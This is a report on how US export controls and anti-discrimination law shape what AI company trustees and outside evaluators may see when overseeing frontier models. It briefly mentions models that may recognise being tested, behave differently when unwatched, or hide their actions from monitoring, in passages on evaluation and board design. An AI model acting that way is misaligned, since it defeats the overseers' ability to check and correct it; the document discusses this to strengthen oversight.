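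Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. The account mentions neither a nationality condition nor export law. No nationality condition is public for METR's work at Anthropic or for the other OpenAI pilots either, but the companies do not appear to have published their full agreements. A security screening could also include a question about citizenship without outsiders knowing.

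Export law applies whether or not the agreement mentions it. Apollo Research began in London, so OpenAI needs to know which legal entity signed the agreement and the citizenship and immigration status of each of the six people Apollo sends. If one is a British citizen on a visa, showing her OpenAI's training code in San Francisco is a deemed export to the United Kingdom. That export needs no license as long as the code is EAR99. Working on site keeps files from crossing a border but does not prevent deemed exports.

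The UK AI Security Institute usually tests models on the company's servers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British institutes and had given outside assessors early checkpoints and release candidates of its o3 model. No published term appears to restrict which of the British institute's staff may take part or where they must work. The institute has still had the most trouble of any of these evaluators, losing access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 and then missing the pre-release tests of a third.

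An overseer who has negotiated good publication rights may still have a gap in her agreement, because an export restriction can stop her from seeing the evidence at all. Redaction terms govern only what she may publish after she has seen it.

### Sorting the file and writing conclusions

The easiest arrangement is to sort the documents before the meeting. Suppose a launch file has 120 pages, of which six contain technology on the control list. If the company separates those six, every member can read the other 114, and the lawyers only have to consider the six. This works well if members receive the original 114 pages, but badly if management summarizes the whole file for everyone because that is simpler.

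Whoever sorts the file also decides how finely to divide it. If an engineer's complaint that the team skipped a test is on the same page as a listed technique, withholding the whole page would hide the complaint. The sorter should therefore remove only the controlled sentences and mark the gaps, though this takes longer than removing whole pages.

The six pages can be replaced with conclusions that omit controlled detail, such as "the model broke into nine of twelve test systems". Nearly anyone may lawfully read that sentence, but its value to an overseer depends on who wrote it. For example, in the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company added that "it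 seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The public sentence was defensible because Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a trustee who read only that sentence would not have known how close the judgment was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Export law did not cause this difference, but a foreign trustee who received only conclusions because of export law would face the same problem with every controlled page.

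A trustee is much better off if an outside evaluator who may lawfully read the detail writes the conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. A trustee who reads such a report relies mainly on METR's judgment, but she still relies on management's choice of what METR could disclose. She should therefore ask whether the company held back anything that would have changed the conclusion.

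### Supervised inspection and hosted testing

Under supervised inspection, an overseer comes to the office, examines the material on a company machine and takes no copies away. This makes theft harder and avoids sending a file abroad. It works for a US citizen who lives in London, but not for a British member who wants to read a listed design, because reading it still counts as a release.

A variation is to let the overseer design an experiment and have an engineer run it. She could, for example, ask whether the model's internal activity changes when it believes no one is watching, and receive only the result. She would be testing management's claim herself without access to the weights. But she would have to trust the engineer to run the test properly, and management would learn her questions beforehand and could prepare the model for them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective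 external evaluation* (2025) argues that a workable system has to protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's, and explores cryptographic and hardware methods for doing so.

Hosted testing gives an overseer more independence. She chooses the questions, reads the answers and can follow up on anything odd without receiving the weights. Under the published rules, this access is probably not a release of the model, so her nationality should seldom matter. Some answers may still need separate review.

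The drawback is that she sees only how the model behaves when she tests it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version just before launch is not enough. Serious harm can happen while the company is still using the model internally. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures and monitoring, which a chat window does not show. And a model may recognize that someone is testing it. OpenAI's terms with Transluce address some of these problems by including at least one internal-only model, the models' raw written reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. But according to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI platform Hugging Face, has warned that reproducing a test may require the weights.

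Hosted access is also the first thing a foreign overseer would lose under an order like the one in June. If a board's foreign members rely on hosted access, the board should have them test the model early and keep their own notes, so that they can still vote on what they found after losing access.

### What a technology control plan has to cover

A technology control plan sets out in writing how a company will keep controlled information from people not authorized to receive it. BIS expects the plan to cover physical and information security, screening, training and regular self-checks. For an oversight board, the most useful part is a list showing, for each member, the material she may see, the country used to determine her license requirements, and the license or exception the company is relying on.

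No AI company appears to have published a plan like this for its overseers. The nearest public equivalent is the confidentiality system that METR (2026) described in February. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. Staff give each unreleased model an animal codename, and only the researchers working on that model's evaluation can generate or see its answers. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes meeting names on a room-booking display and poor soundproofing, either of which could also leak information about a board meeting.

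METR designed this system to prevent leaks, and its description does not mention nationality or export law. An AI company could adapt it fairly easily, because the software already controls access person by person. The company would have to add each person's export-control status, each file's control number and where the person opens the file.

Members travel, and license requirements can depend on where they open controlled material. Morrison Foerster notes that the new license requirements for advanced chip technology going to countries such as Singapore and Brazil exclude qualifying recipients with US headquarters, subject to reporting. A director who wants to open a chip design while in Singapore should ask the company's lawyers before the trip whether the exclusion covers her.

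A plan should also cover what overseers pass on to others. METR is partnering with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so a developer may reasonably want to know which findings METR will share with either body. The plan could let evaluators share conclusions freely but require a check before they share methods or transcripts.

Strict separation can keep the board from recognizing a serious risk. One trustee may learn that a model is good at hiding its actions, while another learns that the monitoring system missed a week of activity. Neither finding is very alarming alone, but if the plan stops the two trustees from talking, the board might not connect them. Somebody outside management should therefore be able to read the whole file, even if most board members cannot.

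### Dividing the board, licensing it or choosing it by status

A subcommittee of members who are not foreign persons can do that job, reading everything and reporting to the full board only what every member is allowed to hear. Similarly, the Defense Department can require foreign-owned defense contractors in the United States to set up a permanent board committee to oversee the protection of classified and export-controlled information. The committee is made up of directors with security clearances and excludes the foreign owner's representatives.

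A subcommittee preserves the board's ability to check management if it chooses its own documents, hires its own expert and writes its own report. The remaining members then rely on colleagues who share their duties, which is better than relying on the people they oversee. But a subcommittee may have only two people, whom management can persuade more easily than five. It also creates two classes of member, and those outside it may stop asking technical questions because they know they won't get answers.

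The company should use the foreign-person test to define membership in the subcommittee. A "US citizens only" rule would exclude green-card holders, which the EAR does not require. The term "U.S. person" is also risky because its meaning varies within the EAR.

Getting licenses in advance preserves more oversight because every licensed member can read the evidence herself. The company can apply when it appoints a member and describe the kinds of material it expects her to need, such as the production steps that appear in biology tests. The license may still limit whom she can consult, and it might not cover a new requirement that BIS imposes by letter.

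Choosing members by citizenship or immigration status is easiest for the lawyers but loses the most expertise. Few people understand deceptive behavior in models, have no stake in the company and can spare two days a month. Excluding foreign nationals might remove the best of them, and may break discrimination law. It also doesn't fully solve the problem, since a US citizen on the board can move to London.

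*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that American AI companies can protect national security through risk-based vetting while still recruiting foreign researchers. The same approach could work for overseers. A company could examine what a candidate would need to see, who else pays her and how she protects her devices, and apply the same checks to Americans. If the EAR require a license, vetting does not remove that requirement, but it may help the company get the license.

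### The security case for restriction

Some restriction makes sense even if every overseer is honest. A company cannot recall model weights once someone has copied them. Part-time overseers often have other employers, use their own devices and work from home, so the company cannot monitor them for theft as closely as it monitors staff. Some are also open to pressure. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and a trustee with family in China may receive a demand that is very hard to refuse.

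Nationality is a crude way to judge these risks, because a US citizen can steal a file or give in to blackmail too. Governments use it partly because they can check it in an afternoon, while interviews take months. That speed is useful when officials believe an adversary is about to get a dangerous capability.

An overseer may also not need to see the most sensitive material. If twenty transcripts contain working steps for producing a pathogen, a trustee deciding whether to launch the model needs to know that the transcripts exist, that an independent specialist thinks the steps would work, and what the company has done in response, but she does not need the steps themselves. The company could sensibly withhold them from every member, including the Americans, and let the board choose the specialist. All the members would then have the same information, and fewer people would know how to make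 the pathogen.

This argument is weaker for material that shows how management behaved. Records of ignored warnings or of disputes over test scores seldom help anyone build a weapon, and overseers can hardly do their job without them.

### Who on the board could see what

To see how these rules combine, suppose all five members of the safety board described earlier meet in San Francisco to decide on a launch. The weights and training code are EAR99. The test transcripts include technology for developing intrusion software. They also include a few production steps for a listed pathogen, and sharing those steps requires a license for every country. Nothing in the file is classified or falls under the ITAR, and no end-use or recipient rule applies.

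The table compares today's rules with an order like the one of June 12, 2026, which required a license to provide the models to any foreign person. A plain "yes" applies under both.

| Board member | Weights | Training code | Test transcripts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen living in London | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canadian citizen with a green card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British citizen living in London | Yes today; license needed under an order | Yes today; unclear under an order | Hacking: yes, under License Exception ACE. Pathogen steps: license needed | Yes |
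| Indian citizen on a visa | Yes today; license needed under an order | Yes today; unclear under an order | Hacking: yes, under License Exception ACE. Pathogen steps: license needed | Yes |
| Chinese-born Canadian citizen on a visa | Yes today; license needed under an order | Yes today; unclear under an order | Hacking: yes. Pathogen steps: license needed | Yes |

The status of the training code is unclear because the June letter named the models but not the code behind them. The letter didn't name the transcripts either, so they probably stay on the same terms as before. A cautious company might still withhold both until it had asked Commerce.

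All five members could vote today on full information if the file left out the pathogen steps. If it included them and there was no license, only the US citizen and the Canadian with a green card could. Under an order, only two members could vote on full information, whether or not the file contained the steps. Commerce's later exemption for employees would not raise that number, because none of the five works for the company.

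The number drops to one if the US citizen joins by video from London. Sending her the pathogen steps would be an export to the United Kingdom, and an order covering every destination would also stop the company from sending her the weights. The company may need to pay for her flight so she can attend in person.

On a board of five, two fully informed members cannot form a majority. The other three could abstain, but then the board might lack a quorum. If they vote based on summaries, the least informed members could decide the outcome. The board could instead require both a majority of the whole board and the agreement of the members who have seen everything for any launch. That would let two people block a launch, so the board should decide whether it wants such a rule before it considers a particular model.

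Boards have reason to plan for another order. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, sees export controls as a way to rein in AI companies. If the government uses them that way, an order might have little to do with the risk posed by any particular overseer.

### When management cites export law too readily

A management team that wants to withhold information from its trustees could say that export law forbids sharing it. Most trustees would find that hard to challenge, because the rules are long and even an honest mistake can lead to a civil penalty. No public case appears to show an AI company doing this.

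An honest company may also withhold too much, because its lawyers can expose it to penalties by wrongly approving a release but usually face no consequences for wrongly refusing one. Overseers therefore need safeguards that don't depend on proving a bad motive.

Management may also have a good reason to withhold information that has nothing to do with export law. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can dispute that reason, and a board could often address a similar concern with a confidentiality agreement. It matters that management gives the real reason, because a board cannot negotiate its way around a federal regulation.

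Some claims should make an overseer suspicious:

- Management says a document is "subject to the EAR" but not that anyone needs a license to see it.
- It cites the deemed-export rule to a green-card holder in California.
- It withholds a table of scores that contains no technology.
- It withholds the same document from the US citizens on the board, in San Francisco, on export grounds.

The first safeguard is a written classification for anything the company withholds. It should give the control number down to the paragraph, the reason for control, the member's country, the exceptions the company considered and the name of the person who decided. A competent lawyer who read "4E001.c, national security, United Kingdom, ACE not considered" would see at once that the company had missed something.

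The overseers should also have their own export lawyer. The company can pay her, but only the overseers should be able to choose or dismiss her. She must be legally allowed to read the withheld material, so that she can tell a foreign trustee whether it is correctly classified without revealing its contents. She may need an engineer's help to judge whether a technical passage is necessary for building something.

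This kind of check has a precedent. METR (2025) read both the full and the redacted versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. Because METR had seen the redacted material, readers learned more from its conclusion than they would have from an assurance by Anthropic.

A log of withheld items lets overseers see patterns in what is withheld. It should record what each member requested and received, the reason for any refusal, and whether the missing material could change her conclusion. Arrangements with current evaluators already include parts of this. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. Apollo Research's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely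 because a finding is unfavorable.

Transluce can also take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings. An AI company should give its own overseers a similar way to appeal above a manager who refuses their request. If any member of the committee hearing the appeal is a foreign person, the company also has to determine the export classification of the unredacted version before sending it to that member.

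Finally, the company needs a deadline for seeking a license. If it plans to launch on March 1, 2027, it would have to apply by December 1, 2026, to leave the full 90 days that BIS's rules allow. If it waited until December 29, it would have only 62 days, the time an average application took in 2025. To keep management from delaying the application until the vote, the company could require it to apply within five working days of withholding information, unless the overseers agree otherwise.

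If the license has not arrived by the vote, the board, not management, should decide whether to wait, rely on an outside evaluator's conclusions, or vote and record the gap in access. Directors of a Delaware company have a legal right to inspect its records for purposes related to their duties, but that right does not override export law. Trustees and advisors may have only the rights in their agreements, so they should negotiate these safeguards before accepting the position.

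## Violations, penalties and unlawful exclusion by nationality

The Commerce Department penalizes companies that release controlled technology to a foreign person without a license. The Justice Department penalizes companies that exclude an overseer because of her citizenship when no law requires it. A company that worries only about unlicensed releases is quite likely to exclude people unlawfully.

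### Penalties for an unlicensed release

The maximum civil fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. That figure dates from January 2025. It still applies because a government shutdown prevented the usual inflation adjustment, according to the White House budget office's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. A willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

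BIS does not have to prove knowledge to impose most civil fines. Integra Technologies, an electronics company, sold parts to Russian users without licenses and, according to BIS, did not realize its error until October 2023. The company then stopped the shipments and reported itself, but still agreed to a $3.3 million penalty, $1.5 million of which BIS suspended. A company that misclassifies a document in good faith and shows it to a foreign trustee could be fined on the same basis.

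It is unclear how BIS would value a release to an overseer who pays nothing. Its penalty guidelines let it consider an item's market value when a transaction has no price. The weights of a leading model might be worth billions of dollars, so a penalty of "twice the value" could also run to billions. BIS does not appear to have applied this approach to a model.

For most other documents, the fixed maximum probably matters more. BIS can charge each release separately, so three unlicensed releases would carry a combined maximum of $1,123,422. A Commerce Department enforcement official told Congress that fines under the 2018 Act are too low to deter violators (Commerce Department, 2026). Representative Keith Self had already proposed raising the limits to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value (Office of Rep. Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*,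 2025).

BIS can also deny a company or person export privileges, which bars them from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR. It can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the party it targets. A denial order could be worse than a fine for a British evaluator who tests American models for a living, because it could stop that work.

### Who can be liable

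The U.S. Code's *Penalties* makes it unlawful to "cause or aid, abet, counsel, command, induce, procure, permit, or approve" a violation. The word "approve" is relevant to directors, since they may vote on an outside evaluator's access. BIS brings cases against individuals. It charged a man named Innhaug with aiding and abetting an unlicensed export by Nordic, a company that surveyed the seabed in Iranian waters (Federal Register, 2020).

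An overseer can also break the law herself. If a US citizen on the board explains a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague who is not allowed to receive it, she has made the release, whatever the company told her. If she knew the colleague needed a license, her conduct might be criminal. A foreign trustee who presses an engineer for a file after the lawyers have said that sharing it with her requires a license risks a charge of soliciting or inducing a violation. Merely asking management whether she may see the file should not create that risk.

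The Act also prohibits false statements to the government and requires applicants to report material changes. If a company tells BIS that an advisor has no other employer and she later joins a foreign laboratory, the company must correct the statement in writing as soon as it learns of the job.

### How long the government has to act

The limitation period is five years for both civil and criminal cases. Representatives Ryan Mackenzie and Joaquin Castro introduced a bill in April 2026 to extend it to ten years (Office of Rep. Ryan Mackenzie, *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). Mackenzie offered the same change as an amendment in June (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), and Senators Husted and Warner proposed it in August (U.S. Senate, *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export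 control violations*, 2026).

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. But in 2024 Congress adopted a ten-year limitations period for sanctions violations, so the government already has ten years to bring a case over a release that also violates the Iran sanctions. A company would be prudent to keep its records of overseers' access for ten years.

### Reporting a mistake to BIS

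A company that discovers an unlicensed release can usually lower its penalty by reporting the release to BIS before the government finds it. BIS's guidelines also treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, which can raise the penalty. If the violation may have been willful, the company should consider also reporting it to the Justice Department's National Security Division, because reporting to BIS alone does not earn credit there.

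BIS may still penalize a company that discloses its own violations. Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip factories, reported that it had caused violations involving EAR99 items in China. BIS still fined it, though less than the statutory maximum of about $5.7 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99 Related Violations in China* (2026).

A company that discovers an unlicensed release of controlled technology to a foreign national should cut off that person's access the same day. Intevac, a California manufacturer, failed to do this and paid a penalty. It discovered that a Russian engineer had received controlled drawings and applied for a license for him, but he received more technology while the application was pending. BIS counted the later releases against Intevac because the company knew by then that he needed a license.

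Intevac eventually got the license, but that did not excuse the earlier releases. BIS also brought three charges because Intevac had stored the technology after giving a foreign national access to it, according to Orrick's *U.S. Government Penalizes Company for Alleged "Deemed Export"* (2014). Once a company knows that a violation has involved an item, the EAR prohibit many dealings with it, including storage, even if the item is the company's own. A company that has shown a trustee a file without the required license should therefore ask BIS what it may still do with that file.

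### What past cases involved

Deemed-export penalties have mostly been small and mostly concerned engineers and students. The table gives four cases. The first three are BIS settlements, reported in the agency's *Illinois-Based Firm Settles Charges of Deemed Export Violations* (2008), a second 2008 release, and *Bureau of Industry and Security Fines California Company for Illegal Export* (2014). The fourth is a Justice Department prosecution under the arms-export rules.

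| Who released it | What and to whom | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ingersoll Machine Tools, 2008 | Machine-tool technology, to Italian and Indian nationals | $126,000 for eight violations |
| Maxim Integrated Products, 2008 | Semiconductor technology, to Iranian and Chinese nationals, along with unlicensed chip exports | $192,000 for 34 violations |
| Intevac, 2014 | Drawings, blueprints and part numbers, to a Russian engineer; also a transmission to its Chinese subsidiary | $115,000 for five violations |
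| John Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor, sentenced in 2009 | Data on plasma devices for military drones, to Chinese and Iranian graduate students | Four years in prison |

Ingersoll's case is a useful warning to companies that worry only about China and Russia, because Italy is a close American ally. Export Law Blog's *Silicon Valley Firm Settles Export Charges* points out that the technology Maxim released to the Iranian national was at the lowest listed level of control. A company could easily overlook such technology because most foreign nationals can see it without a license.

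Roth's case shows how a compliance problem becomes a crime when the person knows the rules apply. The university's export control officer had warned him that the rules covered his work, and he carried on. An overseer who ignores a similar warning would find it hard to claim ignorance.

Civil penalties under the arms-export rules can be much larger. 3D Systems, a 3D printer maker, agreed to pay the State Department $20 million over violations that included releasing technical data to foreign employees (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Company to Pay $20 Million to Settle Export Violation Charges*).

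No public deemed-export penalty appears to concern an AI model, or a trustee or outside evaluator of an AI company. BIS completed 53 administrative enforcement actions in fiscal year 2025, and its *Annual Report to Congress* lists none of them as a deemed-export case. This could mean that companies comply, that BIS has other priorities, or that nobody notices the violations.

Small past fines are a poor guide to future ones. BIS's civil penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, and in February 2026 it fined the equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million, the statutory maximum. The large cases involved shipments to China. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that government training and outreach have slowed as penalties have risen, which makes a company's own compliance work more important.

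### How well the government detects releases

A chip shipped abroad leaves customs records, unlike a conversation in a San Francisco meeting room. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also visit the chip's buyer, and it made 1,840 checks of this kind in fiscal year 2025. A BIS enforcement official has said that the agency lacks the resources "to monitor every export or investigate every potential violation".

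GAO found in 2002 that Commerce screened overseas visa applications for possible deemed exports, but not applications from foreign nationals already in the United States to change their immigration status. It also found that Commerce did little to check whether companies obeyed the conditions of their deemed-export licenses. In 2011, GAO again called for improvements.

Since 2011, employers who sponsor workers for certain visas have had to certify whether the worker will need a deemed-export license. Investigators can start from that certification when the foreign national is an employee, but it helps them much less with an overseer. If a university sponsors a professor's visa, it certifies what she will see at the university and may know nothing about the AI company she advises.

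Some gaps come from the rules. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (October 2023) warned that BIS had left certain deemed exports out of a license requirement for advanced technology, and that this "could pose a significant risk" of releases to China's military. Investigators cannot treat a release as a violation if no license was required, however well they monitor it.

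BIS depends heavily on companies reporting themselves, as Intevac did, and on people inside them speaking up, so the low number of cases is poor evidence that releases are rare.

### When excluding people breaks the law

The main federal law against unlawful exclusion by nationality is 8 USC 1324b, part of the Immigration and Nationality Act. It forbids employers with at least four employees to discriminate by citizenship status when they hire, recruit or dismiss. It protects US citizens, most green-card holders, refugees and asylees. It allows such discrimination when another law, a regulation or a government contract requires it.

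The EAR use section 1324b to define which refugees and asylees are not foreign persons, so an employer has no deemed-export reason to turn away the people that section protects. Green-card holders who fail to apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible can lose this protection, but they are still not foreign persons under the EAR.

Employers have nevertheless paid to settle claims after misreading the export rules:

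- General Motors agreed in April 2023 to pay $365,000. It had combined its export checks with its checks on permission to work, and required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start.
- The law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 in 2018 after it kept non-citizens and dual citizens off a document-review project that involved arms-export data.
- Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 in 2019 over job advertisements that restricted applicants by citizenship status because the company had misunderstood the EAR and the ITAR.

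An oversight board is most likely to repeat Clifford Chance's mistake, because "US citizens only" sounds like a careful rule for a sensitive file. General Motors made a less obvious mistake when it was willing to hire green-card holders but demanded a document from them that it had no reason to require under the export rules.

The Justice Department's interest in these cases has varied. In August 2023, it sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and asylees from applying by wrongly citing export law. It dropped the case in February 2025, but the statute did not change, and an individual can still bring a claim if the department declines to. The law also protects US citizens, so a company cannot reserve a research job for foreign experts on visas.

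Section 1324b does not protect visa holders from citizenship-status discrimination, so a company may refuse to hire a Canadian engineer on a visa because her job would need an export license. It still cannot reject her because of her ancestry or birthplace. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans national-origin discrimination by employers with at least 15 employees, and section 1324b bans it by most employers with four to 14. A company that rejected a Chinese-born Canadian because it considered her Chinese would have a weak defense, since the EAR treat her as Canadian.

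### Whether trustees and advisors are protected

Section 1324b covers hiring "for employment". The immigration regulations define an employee as someone who works for wages or other remuneration, and exclude independent contractors. An unpaid trustee or an advisor who runs her own consulting business is therefore probably not protected. A court would look at the actual relationship, so an "advisor" who works full time under a manager's direction might count as an employee. Title VII has a similar gap in coverage.

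METR employs its evaluators and owes them an employer's usual duties. If an AI company told METR to send only US citizens, METR could break the law by dismissing a green-card holder to comply, because a client's preference is not a legal requirement.

An independent advisor may have a better claim under section 1981, an 1866 civil rights law that protects the right to make contracts and covers people who are not employees. The Second Circuit has held that it bans citizenship discrimination by private parties, but the Fifth Circuit has held that it does not. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allowed a US citizen to sue Meta for allegedly preferring visa holders, and its reasoning should help non-citizens too. A trustee with no contract would have a harder case, although she could argue that her appointment was itself an agreement.

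California's Unruh Act may also help an advisor in San Francisco. It bars businesses from refusing to contract with a person in the state because of citizenship or immigration status, but allows discrimination that federal law requires. A company could rely on that exception to withhold a document that needs a license, but would find it harder to justify refusing to appoint her at all when she could lawfully read most of the file. No court appears to have applied the Act to an AI company's trustee.

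Because these protections are uncertain, a trustee or advisor could ask for a written promise that the company will limit her access only where the law requires it. She could then enforce the promise as a contract, without proving that she was an employee.

### How to ask about status

The company should first decide what the role requires. If a trustee will read only scores and conclusions, it may have no export reason to ask about her citizenship. If she will need controlled files, the company can ask in these steps:

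1. **Choose the person first.** The people making the choice should judge expertise, independence and availability, without seeing passports or export forms. The advertisement can say that some material may require government authorization. It should not say "US citizens only" or "no visa holders".
2. **Ask everyone selected the same question.** A suitable wording is: "Are you a US citizen or national, a lawful permanent resident, a refugee or an asylee?" A yes or no is enough.
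3. **Ask for more only if the answer is no.** The company then needs each current citizenship and permanent residency, with the date she acquired it. It should ask about former citizenships only if the file contains ITAR material, and about birthplace only if it has to apply for a license.
4. **Ask everyone where they will open the files.** This includes US citizens, who may live or travel abroad.

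If the company needs proof from someone who answered yes, it should accept any document that shows one of the listed statuses. A green-card holder should not have to produce a foreign passport as well. The company should also not treat an expired green card as proof that her permanent residency has ended, because the status can outlast the card.

For employees, the company must keep export questions separate from Form I-9, the federal form for checking permission to work. General Motors had to separate the two processes as part of its settlement. The company should use a separate form and file for them, and preferably different staff. An unpaid trustee or independent contractor does not normally complete an I-9 for the company, so the company has no reason to ask her for I-9 documents.

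The export officer should keep the answers and tell the board's staff only what each member may receive. If a member needs a license, the company can still appoint her on schedule. The nominating committee should not reopen its choice merely because the paperwork will take two months.
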